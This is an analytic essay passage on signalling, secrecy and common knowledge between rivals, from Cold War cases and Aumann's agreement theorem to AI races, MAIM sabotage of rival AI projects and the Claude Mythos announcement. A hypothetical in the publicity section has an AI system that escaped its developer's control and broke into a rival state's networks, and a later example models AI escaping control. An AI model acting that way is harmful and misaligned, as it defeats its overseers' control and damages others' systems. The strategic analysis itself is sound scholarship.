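By the 1980s the United States had regained some of the capability, and this time it was much more open about it. The navy's most senior officers discussed it in testimony to Congress. They were now confident that the Soviets would have great trouble building quiet submarines, even if the Soviets knew a lot about how the Americans found them. A former official told Green and Long that the aim was to show the Soviets that "the mountain" of American military and industrial power was too high to climb. Long thinks this was fairly effective. The official's remark is good evidence of what the Americans intended,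 but we would need Soviet evidence to know what the Soviets concluded.

A government can sometimes show what a weapon does but hide how it works, so it doesn't have to choose between revealing the weapon and keeping it secret. Green and Long believe the United States did this with stealth aircraft, which are hard to detect by radar. It let the Soviets learn that the aircraft were real, and allegedly fed them false technical information. In 1988 the CIA had no evidence of a Soviet system that could counter stealth aircraft.

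### Bluff, disbelief and alarm

A government that can mislead a rival about how a weapon works can also mislead it about whether the weapon works. Holmes cites the strategist Edward Luttwak on Soviet warships, which carried their missiles, guns and antennas in plain view on deck, while American ships kept their missiles inside the hull. The Soviet ships looked more powerful, but Luttwak considered the American technology far superior. A government may also reveal just enough to make a rival waste money. In *Selective Disclosure*, Mahnken mentions provoking competitors into paying for defences against a capability they only partly understand.

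Because governments bluff, their rivals also doubt true claims. Suppose North thinks there is a 20% chance that South has a certain weapon. South would certainly claim to have it if it did, but there is an 80% chance that it would claim the same if it didn't. The claim raises North's estimate only to 0.20/(0.20 + 0.64), or 24%. A demonstration that South could fake only 5% of the time would instead raise it to 83%. Even a detailed account from people who should know may not be enough. ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?* reports that when the journalist Nicholas Thompson told James Woolsey, a former director of the CIA, about Perimeter, Woolsey hoped to God that the Soviets had been "more sensible than that".

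A rival that believes what it sees may be more frightened than the government intended. The American displays of the 1980s are an example, because a country that can sink its rival's missile submarines could be preparing to attack first and escape retaliation. IDA, an American defence research institute, recounts that the Soviet intelligence service had been running a large operation since 1981 to look for signs of such an attack. The political scientist Barry Posen, who challenged parts of the navy's plans at the time, discusses the risk of nuclear escalation in an interview with Filipoff in *1980s Maritime Strategy Series*. The danger is that a government about to lose its submarines has a reason to fire their missiles while it can.

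States can also be alarmed by a capability that a rival doesn't have. In 1985 a Pentagon booklet showed a Soviet building firing a laser beam into the sky. According to the National Security Archive, an American research institute, the long Soviet search for such weapons had by then failed completely. In 1987 Yevgeny Velikhov, a Soviet physicist, suggested that Gorbachev offer to open the secret test site to Americans so that they could see this. Revealing a weakness can reassure a rival much as a concession does, though few governments like to do it.

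### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

During the Cold War, each superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a nuclear attack, a situation known as mutual assured destruction. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that something similar already applies to AI. If one state tried to gain dominance by building superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project before it was finished, because they would be in danger whether the state kept control of the system or lost it. Hendrycks and colleagues call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

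MAIM is a claim about both what states can do to a rival's project and what they know. States could steal information from the project, covertly spoil its training runs, openly attack its data centres with malware or, as a last resort, bomb them. For the threat to prevent a race, each state has to be able to see when a rival's project has become dangerous. Each also has to believe that the rival would notice if its own project became dangerous, and would act. Hendrycks and colleagues say that states need only recognise their situation collectively, and that each side's readiness to attack "must be common knowledge", so that nobody mistakes limited sabotage for the start of a war.

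They also describe MAIM as the default, which is harder to accept. Rivals may well be able to sabotage each other by default, but it doesn't follow that either government believes the other would do it. A caption in the paper refers to what will be true "once MAIM is common knowledge", which suggests that it wasn't yet.

Green and Long's work points to another difficulty. Many of these cyberattacks rely on flaws that the target could fix, so a government that proves it has such an attack risks losing it. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the results of training runs are hard to predict even without bugs, which would help to conceal many of these attacks. Concealment is useful for delaying a rival, but a rival that blames its own engineers won't feel deterred. Missiles don't have this problem, because everyone knows that they exist, and according to Hendrycks and colleagues no one can currently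 defend an above-ground data centre against hypersonic ones. But using missiles would be far more likely to start a war, so a threat to use them may be harder to believe.

### Can a rival see how far a project has got?

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) makes the best-known objection to this plan. Spies and satellites can count chips and data centres, but progress also depends on new algorithms, which are much harder to see. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American policymakers in January 2025 with a model that needed far less computing power than competing American models. A breakthrough might also come too quickly for a rival to react, and the rival would have to watch many laboratories at once. The spying that MAIM requires could also raise tensions, because a state that can inspect its rival's work can steal it.

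Mistakes in either direction could be disastrous. If China bought huge numbers of chips for an ordinary cloud computing service, the United States might mistake this for an attempt to build superintelligence and attack. Or it might miss a new design and do nothing until China had superintelligence. Each side would also know that a nervous rival might attack, which would give it a reason to attack first.

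Hendrycks and colleagues anticipated some of this. They propose that states use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections of each other's data centres, rather than rely only on spies. They also suggest that AI systems could eventually carry out the inspections and report only whether a site was breaking the rules, without revealing its secrets. The objection is that such inspectors don't exist yet and may arrive too late.

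Hendrycks has since answered his critics in a response written with Khoja. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney's review of the arguments for and against MAIM, draws partly on that response. In MAIM's favour, Delaney notes that American AI companies probably can't keep their work secret from Chinese intelligence, and that a runaway acceleration of AI research would probably take months or years, long enough to notice. Vague limits can also deter. For example, Russia can't be sure which drone incursion would lead a NATO country to shoot the drone down, but the possibility makes Russia more careful.

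The restraint game suggests that a rival can deter racing even if its observation is far from perfect, but a government has little reason to hold back if it may be sabotaged anyway. Suppose the danger cost is 1, so a country gains 1 by racing against a restrained rival, and a sabotaged country loses 3. If the rival would sabotage a racing country 60% of the time and a restrained one, by mistake, 10% of the time, racing raises the chance of sabotage by 50 percentage points. The average loss from racing is then 1.5, which exceeds the gain, so the country does better to hold back. If the rival would sabotage a restrained country 40% of the time, racing raises the chance by only 20 points. The average loss falls to 0.6, and the country does better to race.

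Delaney estimates a 70% chance that China would expect American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless, a 60% chance that it would then resort to serious sabotage, and a 60% chance that the United States would back down. Together these give about a 25% chance that MAIM delays AI development by six months or more. He has doubts about the last step partly because China has issued many "final warnings" that came to little, so American leaders might think it was bluffing.

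### When knowing who is ahead makes a race more dangerous

Inspections would also tell each country how close its rival was, and in some models that makes matters worse. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal publication 2016) models teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability that is equally likely to be anything from 0 to μ, and chooses a level of safety s from 0 to 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI then works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Enmity, e, measures how much a team minds a rival's success, from not at all (e = 0) to as much as it would mind a disaster (e = 1).

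For two teams, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Enmity e | Range of capability μ | Teams know no one's capability | Each knows only its own | Each knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

When both capabilities are known, the teams' safety levels depend on the gap between them. At e = 1, a leader that is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of only 0.3, because if it chose a higher level, the other team would gain by cutting its own safety to overtake it. When each team knows only its own capability, strong teams can be careful, while weak ones take risks. A weak team wins only if the other is weak too, which is unlikely when capabilities vary widely.

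In this model, it is always safest if nobody knows anyone's capability, even their own. Knowing both capabilities rather than only one's own adds to the danger when enmity is highest, but can reduce it when enmity is low and capability matters little compared with cutting corners, as in the last row. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that secrecy can make it harder to build trust.

The model assumes that the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, allow for luck. In their version, a state whose performance is k₁ beats a state whose performance is k₂ with probability

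e^(mk₁) / (e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂)),

where e is now the mathematical constant and m measures how decisive a small lead is. With m = 1, a state that is 0.5 ahead wins 62% of the time. With m = 10, it wins more than 99% of the time.

Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only when the race is highly decisive, meaning that a tiny lead is almost sure to bring victory. States that discover they are far apart in capability compete less, while states that discover they are close cut safety drastically to win. In less decisive races, the first effect outweighs the second, so public knowledge is safer.

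History offers an example of the benefit. Fear of a German atomic bomb drove the American effort to build one in the Second World War, and Albert Einstein later said that if he had known the Germans would fail, "I would have done nothing for the bomb". For AI, it matters a great deal whether a lead of a few months would be decisive. People who expect AI to improve itself rapidly tend to think it would be, so they should be more worried about revealing a close race.

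### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model it considered too dangerous to release to everyone. The Los Angeles Times reported in May that people across the industry and government saw it as an unprecedented cyberweapon, able to break into government databases, banks and hospitals.

The announcement came from a company, but it gave both governments information about American capabilities. It also came close to what Green and Long recommend, since it revealed what the model could do without handing the model over. A company loses sales by holding back a product, which makes its claims about danger somewhat more believable, though such claims are also good publicity.

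A rival could draw two conclusions from Mythos: that AI has become more dangerous for everybody, and that the United States is winning. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department under Biden, told the Los Angeles Times that many Chinese technologists were impressed "to the point of despair". In the restraint game, if the announcement raised both countries' estimates of the danger from 3 to 4, the critical confidence would fall from 67% to 50%. But if it also convinced them that winning was worth more, so that the gain from racing rose from 2 to 3, the critical confidence would rise to 75%.

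There is some evidence that the announcement moved the two governments towards talks. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that, before Trump's visit to Beijing, shared alarm over Mythos had prompted quiet discussions about an emergency channel for AI. Sullivan said that the Trump administration had shown little interest in such a dialogue until "the past few weeks". After the leaders met, China's foreign ministry announced that they had agreed to hold one.

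This is stronger evidence of a change of mind in Washington than in Beijing. Sullivan was describing a change in the American position, and the newspaper quotes no Chinese official saying that Mythos had caused alarm. China had already favoured an emergency channel in 2023, although at the Geneva talks the next year its delegates dismissed American fears of runaway AI as academic. The summit also gave both governments a reason to look for something to agree on. Mythos probably helped to change minds in the White House, but Beijing may have agreed to talk because it was alarmed, because it had fallen behind or because it had wanted a channel all along.

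## What both sides know but neither admits

A government that catches a rival in a hostile act sometimes says nothing, and the rival says nothing either, though both know what happened. Bloch and McManus (2024), in *Denying the Obvious*, compare this to a class in which the professor forbids outside reading. If a student looks at a phone, the professor can ignore it without losing authority, because he might not have noticed, but it is much harder to ignore a student who holds up a newspaper.

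Leaders can face the same pressure. Suppose the danger cost in the restraint game is 4 and each country is 80% confident that the other will hold back. Restraint is then worth 3.8 to North, and racing only 2.6. North discovers a small act of sabotage by South, which its leader is willing to overlook. But if the public finds out, he will look weak unless he retaliates by racing, and looking weak lowers his payoff by 2. Restraint is then worth only 1.8, so he races. South expects this and races too, and each gets 1. Neither leader learns anything about the danger from the publicity, but it lowers North's payoff from restraint, so both would rather keep the sabotage quiet.

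### Carson's theory of covert war

The political scientist Austin Carson set out a theory of such silences in *Facing Off and Saving Face* (2015), an article on the Korean War, and extended it in a book, *Secret Wars* (2018). He studies major powers that secretly join other countries' wars. Earlier explanations were that states hide their forces to gain a military advantage, or that leaders hide a war from voters who would oppose it. Neither explains why an enemy that discovers the secret would help keep it.

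Carson argues that both powers stay silent because they want to keep the war limited. He borrows from the sociologist Erving Goffman, who studied how people save face, and describes a "backstage" where rivals can exceed the limits of a war without an audience that demands retaliation. Since major powers usually detect each other's covert operations, a state that takes the trouble to hide its role also suggests to its rival that it doesn't want a bigger war. Carson calls the resulting silence tacit collusion.

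A covert operation can also carry a threat. Carson said on a University of Chicago podcast that he had found American discussions of covertly harassing North Vietnam so that its leaders would notice and fear something worse. Open harassment would have caused a much larger incident.

In *Roundtable 11-18 on Secret Wars*, introduced by Goddard (2020), one of three reviewers says the theory correctly accounted for 12 of the 16 interventions in Carson's book. Another reviewer, Dan Reiter, points out that some operations are too big to hide. When China entered the Korean War in 1950, it needed a huge army to try to drive American forces off the peninsula. It sent that army openly, though it called the soldiers volunteers.

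### Russian voices over Korea

The Soviet Union hid its part in the Korean War. The historian Kathryn Weathersby told American RadioWorks that Soviet pilots wore Chinese uniforms. The Soviet Union sent an estimated 40,000 to 70,000 people to fly fighters and operate anti-aircraft weapons, and they fought in every major air battle from late 1950 to the spring of 1953. According to Soviet records, they shot down 1,097 aircraft, although air forces often overstate such figures.

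The disguise did not fool the Americans for long. At the end of March 1951, the CIA (1951) reported the first acceptable evidence that Soviet pilots were flying some of the enemy planes. The US Air Force had intercepted urgent conversations in excellent Russian between aircraft and ground controllers, unlike the traffic it heard during training. By August, every pilot and controller that American intelligence had heard on the network was Russian.

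American pilots in the Korean War knew from their own experience that they were fighting Soviet pilots. A historian of the war wrote in The Washington Times (2003) that many of the Americans had told him they heard Russian voices every day. Yet General Hoyt Vandenberg, the Air Force chief of staff, publicly declared that Communist China had become one of the world's major air powers.

Weathersby thinks that President Truman went along with the fiction to prevent a public outcry. The historian in The Washington Times thinks that much of the American public would have demanded all-out war, which neither Truman nor Stalin wanted. The CIA report shows that Washington knew but doesn't show why it kept quiet. Officials may also have wanted to hide how well they could listen to Soviet radio, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the government could have cited what its own pilots heard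 in combat.

Carson told the University of Chicago podcast that the two governments never explicitly agreed to keep the secret. Each had to infer what the other was doing. Washington could see that Moscow was disguising its pilots and keeping them away from the front line, where a downed pilot might be captured. The CIA already expected the Soviets to protect only supply lines.

Moscow had a harder problem, because the Americans would also have been silent if they hadn't noticed the Soviet pilots. Suppose Soviet officials thought there was a 50% chance that the Americans had identified the pilots, and a 60% chance that they would keep quiet if they had. Silence would then lower the first estimate to 0.3/(0.3 + 0.5), or 38%. It would be evidence of collusion only to officials who were already fairly sure that the Americans knew. Soviet officials had good reason to be sure, since their pilots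 were speaking Russian over the radio during battles.

The Americans also hinted broadly at what they knew when, in April 1953, General Mark Clark offered a reward to any enemy pilot who delivered a modern combat aircraft to South Korea. Robert Cutler (1953), in *Memorandum by the Special Assistant to the President for National Security Affairs*, records that the leaflets advertising the offer were in Chinese, Korean and Russian. A Soviet official who saw one would have had little doubt about what the Americans knew, but the leaflets don't show what Moscow actually inferred.

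### Was it common knowledge between the governments?

What two governments know about each other is easily confused with what their publics know and what officials have said. In Korea, the governments probably hid very little from each other. Washington knew about the pilots, and Moscow had good reason to think that Washington knew. The next order of belief is less certain, because the Americans listened in secret and an intercepted conversation was not a public event. But after the Russian leaflets, Washington had good reason to think Moscow realised that the Americans knew. By then, the pilots' involvement was probably common p-belief between the two governments, with p fairly high.

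The Korean case is therefore good evidence that governments work together to hide things from their publics, but weaker evidence that they avoid common knowledge between themselves.

The Cuban missile crisis shows that two governments can have common knowledge of something they won't admit. In October 1962, Robert Kennedy privately told the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, that the United States would remove its missiles from Turkey. When the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev put this bargain in a letter, Kennedy gave the letter back. Both governments knew what they had agreed to, but the Americans did not want a document that could later become public.

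### Veiled bribes

People also avoid saying things that both speaker and listener understand. *The logic of indirect speech* (Pinker, Nowak and Lee, 2008) gives three reasons, one of which is that a speaker may not know whether the listener is friendly. *Rationales for Indirect Speech* (Lee and Pinker) uses the example of a driver who might bribe a policeman. Suppose the policeman is equally likely to be corrupt or honest, a ticket costs $100, a bribe costs $50, and an arrest for bribery costs the equivalent of $1,000.

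- If the driver says nothing, he pays $100.
- If he openly offers a bribe, a corrupt policeman takes the $50 and an honest one arrests him, for an average cost of $525.
- If he wonders aloud whether they could settle the matter here, a corrupt policeman takes the $50, while an honest one ignores the remark and writes the ticket. The average cost is $75.

A second reason is that a blunt request can damage a relationship even when no fine is at stake. If a man invites a friend up to see his etchings and she declines, they can remain friends with less awkwardness than if he had openly asked her to sleep with him.

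The third reason addresses why the wording should matter even though she probably understood him perfectly well. Pinker and colleagues argue that direct speech creates common knowledge, while a hint leaves room for higher-order doubt even if both people are confident about what it meant. She may wonder whether he realises that she understood, and he may wonder whether she knows that he knows he was turned down. They can use these doubts to carry on as before. According to the Association for Psychological Science, Pinker thinks people sometimes avoid common knowledge to preserve a relationship.

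Governments may benefit less from such doubts, because they have analysts whose job is to remove them. But a direct statement also gives people a fixed point around which to coordinate, as Pinker and colleagues note. If the Soviet Union had announced that its pilots were fighting Americans, then allies, newspapers and members of Congress would all have known that the others expected a response. Truman could not have met that expectation by saying he had known for years.

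### Israel's undeclared weapons

In Korea, much of the public didn't know, but most foreign governments and anyone who reads about the subject believe that Israel has had nuclear weapons for decades. Israel neither confirms nor denies this, and says only that it will not be the first to introduce nuclear weapons to the Middle East. It kept to this policy after Mordechai Vanunu, a former technician at the Dimona nuclear site, gave photographs and a detailed account to a British newspaper in 1986. Scholars call the policy nuclear opacity.

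The United States helped to create the arrangement. In July 1969, Henry Kissinger advised President Nixon that the United States would ideally stop Israel from having nuclear weapons, but that its minimum aim might be to keep Israel's possession of them from becoming an established international fact. Nixon met the Israeli prime minister, Golda Meir, that September. Historians generally think they reached an understanding that Israel would not test or announce a weapon and the United States would stop pressing it to give up the programme.

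If Israel had announced that it had nuclear weapons, other governments would have had to respond. Washington would have had to choose between an ally and its campaign against the spread of nuclear weapons, and Arab governments would have come under pressure to build or acquire their own. Unlike the Soviet Union, which kept Perimeter secret, Israel loses little deterrence by staying silent, because its rivals already believe it has the weapons.

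The case doesn't fit tacit collusion perfectly. Egypt has complained about Israel's weapons at international meetings for decades, so Israel's adversaries are not helping to keep a secret. Israel's own admission seems to be what matters, because other governments would find that challenge hard to ignore.

| | What the governments knew | What the public could learn at the time | What officials said |
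|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet pilots in Korea | Washington had firm evidence by March 1951 | Little, apart from what pilots said | The enemy air force was Chinese |
| Missiles in Turkey, 1962 | Leaders on both sides knew of the bargain | Almost nothing | There had been no bargain |
| Israel's nuclear weapons | Most believe they exist | A great deal | Israel neither confirms nor denies |

### Do denials work when the truth is obvious?

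A denial can prevent escalation only if it changes how somebody reacts. Bloch and McManus tested this on Americans who read a fictional news story about an attack that sank two American oil tankers in the Persian Gulf. Every version included evidence of who had done it. Some participants read that the accused government claimed responsibility, and others that it denied any involvement. The researchers then measured support for condemnation, sanctions, airstrikes and war on a combined scale from 0 to 100.

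| Accused country | Evidence | Participants | Effect of a denial on support for escalation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran | Observers said the ships looked Iranian | 954 | about 14 points lower |
| Qatar | Observers said the ships looked Qatari | 477 | about 20 points lower |
| Iran | Eyewitnesses, satellite images, intelligence and press investigations | 492 | about 3 points lower, which may be chance |

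The denials worked largely because they made some people less sure who was responsible. Bloch and McManus estimate that this doubt accounted for 32% of the effect in the first experiment and 60% in the second. Participants who read a denial also worried less that the United States would lose its reputation if it did nothing, even when the evidence was strong. In an earlier experiment about an explosion at a NATO base, Pischedda and Cheon found that a Russian denial made no significant difference.

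A denial can calm the public if people can plausibly believe it, but there is little evidence that it does much once the truth is plain. This fits Korea, where most Americans had no proof, better than it fits open secrets. The study participants were ordinary citizens, however, and leaders may care more about whether a rival has openly challenged them.

Many covert operations now look like open secrets. Cormac and Aldrich (2018), in *Grey is the new black*, argue that new technology, changes in the media and the use of special forces and private military companies have made plausible denials harder to sustain. Yet leaders still use covert action, and they are embracing implausible denials for the ambiguity these create. Starting in 2014, the Kremlin denied for over a year that Russian soldiers were fighting in eastern Ukraine, although outside observers had quickly identified them. A government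 might issue such a denial to keep a conflict limited, but it might also want time to gain more ground. A rival that read the denial as a sign of restraint could be badly wrong.

Duffield (2024), in *A narrative approach to analysis of covert action*, rejects explanations based on managing risk. He thinks covert action serves the stories about threats that matter to the audiences who keep a state's leaders in power. On this view, a leader might deny an operation because admitting it would undermine the story, regardless of the effect on the risk of war.

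Leaks are a further problem for Carson's theory, as Jessica Weeks argues in Goddard's roundtable. A democratic leader who hides his response to an enemy looks passive, and if the secret gets out, voters may feel that he evaded the usual checks on his power. Carson replies that covert operations don't have to be perfectly secret. A president can, for example, use a closed briefing to show hawkish legislators that he is doing more than he appears to be.

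Carson also finds that a state is more likely to keep a rival's secret when nobody else is exposing it. Collusion is therefore itself a coordination problem, since a government gains little by staying silent about something an ally is about to publish. Collusion probably worked better in 1951 than it would now, when anyone can buy satellite pictures.

### When publicity helps and when it hurts

The restraint game can combine the benefits and costs of publicity. Let k be what publicity costs a leader who holds back. Restraint then pays when

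q ≥ (g + k)/c.

Publicity can raise q, the country's confidence that its rival will cooperate, but it can also raise the level of confidence the country needs before it will show restraint. Publicity helps when the main problem is doubt about the rival, and hurts when it means that restraint would be seen as backing down.

Suppose the danger cost is 4, and an AI system developed in South breaks into North's computer networks. North suspects an attack, and its confidence in South's restraint falls to 40%. In fact, South had lost control of the system. If South admits this and hands over the records, North's confidence rises to 70%. But if South does so publicly, North's voters demand retaliation, so k equals 1.

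| What South does | North's confidence | Confidence North needs | What North does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says nothing | 40% | 50% | Races |
| Admits the accident privately | 70% | 50% | Restrains |
| Admits the accident publicly | 70% | 75% | Races |

Here the two governments do best to create common knowledge between themselves and keep it from their publics. But if the accident frightened voters so much that they would punish a leader for racing, k would be negative, and a public admission would be better than a private one. A joint declaration of restraint can work the same way.

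The stakes matter too. John Schuessler, another of Carson's reviewers, points out that the theory applies only to wars that both sides fear to enlarge but could accept losing. He doubts it would cover a war between the United States and China over Taiwan. Governments that saw the race for advanced AI as a fight for survival might likewise have little interest in sparing each other embarrassment.

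A private understanding can also leave out people who may need to know, as the unwritten one from Shenzhen may have. In the example above, North's leader might keep South's accident so quiet that his own engineers, not knowing what went wrong, make the same mistake.

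## Why rivals with the same facts can disagree about a risk

South could hand over its records of the accident to calm North, but North's analysts might study them and still think the technology is more dangerous than South's analysts do. Aumann proved in 1976 that two ideally rational people cannot keep disagreeing if they have common knowledge of each other's estimates, even if they have different information. Governments do keep disagreeing, so the proof is useful mainly for identifying which of its conditions they fail to meet.

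### Agreeing to disagree

Aumann's agreement theorem concerns two people with a common prior, meaning they would assign the same probabilities if they had the same information. Each then learns something and revises her probability for some event. If the revised probabilities are common knowledge, they must be equal.

Two people can know each other's probabilities for an event and still disagree, as the example of Ann and Bob shows. Ann's gauge shows only whether a river is in the lower two of its four levels or the upper two. Bob's alarm rings only at level 4. Suppose the four levels are equally likely, and a ferry stops running at level 1, where the water is too shallow, and at level 4, where the river floods. The river is at level 1. Ann can't tell level 1 from level 2, so she thinks there is a 1/2 chance that the ferry has stopped. Bob can't tell levels 1, 2 and 3 apart, so he puts the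 chance at 1/3.

Ann knows Bob's figure, because his alarm is silent at both levels she considers possible. Bob knows hers, because she would say 1/2 whatever her gauge read. They still disagree. But Bob doesn't know that Ann knows his figure. For all he knows, the river is at level 3, where Ann would have to allow for a ringing alarm and a Bob who was certain that the ferry had stopped. So his figure is not common knowledge. (Apart from the ferry, the example is Aumann's.)

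The proof uses the region of states that can be reached by moving from cell to cell in Aumann's test. If Ann's figure is common knowledge, it is the same in each of her cells within that region. The probability for the whole region is an average over those cells, so it equals her figure. Bob's cells cover the same region, so if his figure is also common knowledge, it equals the same probability and therefore equals Ann's.

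In the river example, the region is all four levels, and the ferry stops at half of them. Ann puts the probability of a stop at 1/2 in both her cells. Bob would put it at 1/3 in his cell with three levels and at 1 in his cell with one. Weighted by the number of levels in each cell, his answers also average 1/2, but he and Ann can differ because his answer depends on which cell he is in.

### Talking until the numbers meet

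Now suppose Ann and Bob take turns announcing their current estimates.

1. Ann says 1/2. Bob learns nothing, since she would have said this at any level.
2. Bob says 1/3. This shows that his alarm is silent, so level 4 is out. Ann knew that already, and her estimate stays at 1/2.
3. Ann says 1/2 again. With level 4 out, a "high" reading would have told her that the river was at level 3 and the ferry was running, and she would have said 0. Bob can therefore rule out level 3.
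4. Bob says 1/2.

Ann said the same thing twice, and Bob changed his mind only after the second time. The economists Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis studied this kind of exchange in 1982. The exchange always ends in agreement if there are finitely many possible states.

Aaronson (2005), in *The Complexity of Agreement*, asked how long it takes. He had suspected that the conversation might last absurdly long, which would explain why honest people disagree, but he proved the opposite. For the two estimates to come within ε of each other with probability at least 1 − δ, the number of messages needed is at most of the order of

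1/(δε²).

The number of messages needed to nearly agree doesn't depend on how much the two people know. Each announcement takes account of the one before, so the average square of the announced estimate, taken over all possible states of the world, never falls. (For Ann and Bob, it goes from 0.25 to 0.33 to 0.375 and stays there.) This average can't exceed 1, and it rises by at least δε² with each message while the probability that successive estimates differ by more than ε is at least δ. Two officials would therefore need at most about a thousand messages to get within 10 percentage points of each other with 90% probability. The calculations are a bigger obstacle. Aaronson found a method for people with limited computing power, but its running time grows exponentially with 1/(δ³ε⁶), which is a billion in this case, and he says it is not practical.

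Agreement also doesn't guarantee accuracy. Suppose two people each see a different one of two tossed coins and have to estimate the chance that the coins match. They immediately agree on 1/2, although their two observations together would show whether the coins match. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) lists as an open question when the agreed estimate will be approximately correct.

In an example from Aaronson, Bob thinks there is a 5% chance of useful quantum computers by 2050, and Alice tells him that she thinks it is 90%. If both meet the theorem's conditions, Alice should expect Bob's new estimate to be 90% on average, whereas in an ordinary argument he might politely move to 10 or 15%. So if North can confidently predict that South's estimate will still be lower than North's after South hears it, at least one of them doesn't meet the conditions.

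### How much evidence is behind a number

An estimate doesn't show how much evidence supports it. Suppose North and South each test the same kind of AI system for a dangerous failure. Both start by treating every failure rate as equally likely, so a country that has seen f failures in n tests puts the chance of failure in the next test at (f + 1)/(n + 2). Each knows that the other ran either one test or four, with equal probability. In fact both ran four, and North saw three failures while South saw one.

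| | North's estimate | South's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Before talking | 67% | 33% |
| After hearing the other's first estimate | 55% | 45% |
| After hearing the other's second estimate | 50% | 50% |

When North hears South's estimate of 33%, it can't tell whether South had one failure in four tests or ran a single test without a failure. It thinks the single test more likely, so it gives South's estimate less weight than its own and revises its own to 55%. North would have moved to 48% if it had run only one test, so South can infer that North ran four. North can likewise infer from South's revised estimate of 45% that South ran four. Both then know that there were four failures in eight tests. Aumann described this situation with a coin and an unknown number of tosses.

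Governments might like a procedure that doesn't require them to hand over test results, but here the second estimate revealed those results. A government whose estimates could expose a spy will round them off or stop sharing them. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* similarly argues that the obstacles to sharing data can also make it hard for honest estimates to become common knowledge.

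Governments also have reasons to lie, because in the restraint game each gains if its rival is alarmed enough to hold back. If South would say 67% whatever its tests had shown, North learns nothing from hearing it. Aumann's two people, by contrast, trust the probabilities they tell each other.

Even honest estimates may reflect what a government wants to believe. Aumann reports that the psychologist Amos Tversky suggested people disregard unpleasant information. A ministry that has spent a decade promoting AI has a motive to find it safe, and a rival that suspects this bias may discount the ministry's estimate, even if the estimate is unbiased. *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree* (2015) points out that Aumann's proof tacitly assumes common knowledge that both people start from the same prior and revise it correctly. Two rational governments could therefore keep disagreeing because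 each doubted that the other was rational.

### Where priors come from

Even if the two governments are honest, unbiased and sure of each other, they may have started from different priors. John Harsanyi, whom Aumann cites, argued that people who have always had the same information have no rational basis for holding different probabilities.

Aaronson extends this with an argument he credits partly to Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson. If two people have different priors, something must have caused the difference, perhaps their schools or their friends. Before that influence they had the same prior, so the apparent difference in priors was a difference in experience. Tracing the causes back far enough leads to their genes, and it is hard to see why someone should trust an opinion she wouldn't hold if she had different genes.

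This is a good reason for a government to be less sure of itself, but it doesn't settle what the government should believe instead. A government can use the rules of probability to revise an estimate, but not to choose its starting point. Two governments might both admit that their starting points were accidents of history and still have no neutral one to adopt. Aumann allowed that his theorem might count against Harsanyi, since people who respect each other's opinions do "disagree heartily", though he thought biases could also explain this.

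In this example, two rivals have different priors. North starts with a 50% probability that advanced AI will escape control, and South starts with 5%. Both then see the same series of warning signs, each four times as likely if the danger is real as if it is not.

| Warning signs both have seen | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5% |
| 1 | 80% | 17% |
| 2 | 94% | 46% |
| 3 | 98% | 77% |
| 4 | 99.6% | 93% |

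The two governments would still disagree even if all these numbers were common knowledge. The first warning widens the gap between their estimates from 45 to 63 percentage points, although both governments interpret it in the same way. An official in North might easily mistake this for bad faith.

*Tractable Agreement Protocols* (2024) shows that requiring people to be calibrated in their conversations can replace the assumptions of a common prior and perfect reasoning. Roughly, when a calibrated forecaster says 30%, the event happens 30% of the time. Governments could build a record of calibration on ordinary forecasts, but nobody has one for forecasts of AI catastrophes.

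### When both sides expect to win

Two countries may go to war because both expect to win. Suppose they dispute territory worth 100, and a war would cost each of them 10. If each thinks it has a 70% chance of winning, each expects 60 from fighting, and no division of the territory can give both that much. If they agree that their chances are even, each expects only 40, and many divisions would give both more than that.

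If two countries have a common prior, they can both be optimistic about their chances in a war only because of private information, such as a hidden weapon. They could avoid the war by revealing what they know, but bluffing and the need for secrecy get in the way.

The agreement theorem seems to rule out even this kind of war. Suppose war happens only if both countries choose it over an equal split, and each can see the other's choice. It is then common knowledge that each puts its own chance of winning above 60%. Averaging over the same set of states, as in Aumann's proof, would give each country more than a 60% chance of winning, which is impossible. A country that sees its rival willing to fight should suspect hidden strength and become less confident.

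But one willing country can be enough to start a war, and a country may knowingly risk one. Suppose South wins 70% of the time if it has a secret weapon and 40% if it doesn't. North thinks there is a 20% chance that South has one. If North offers South 60, South accepts either way, and North keeps 40. If North offers 30, South accepts only if it has no weapon. North then has an 80% chance of keeping 70 and a 20% chance of fighting a war worth 20 to it. That averages 60, which is more than 40, so North offers 30.

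If South refuses, North learns that South has the weapon. Both sides then agree about who is likely to win, but they fight anyway. North would prefer to raise its offer, but if South expected a higher offer, it would refuse the first one even without the weapon. Private information can therefore cause a war without a disagreement that both sides know about, so the theorem doesn't rule out optimism as a cause of war.

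Countries with different priors can disagree without secrets or lies. Suppose the better army wins two battles in three, and North and South are each 80% sure that their own army is better. Talking won't help, because each already knows everything the other knows, but battles will. After North has won four in a row, South thinks there is an 80% chance that North's army is better, and may be ready to settle. Rivals in an AI race might learn from minor accidents in a similar way, but not if the first convincing evidence is the catastrophe itself.

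Inspections can help when rivals disagree because of secrets, but when they disagree because they hold different priors, they need a test whose meaning both sides accept in advance. One group of researchers has tried to find such tests for AI risk.

### Eight weeks of argument about AI

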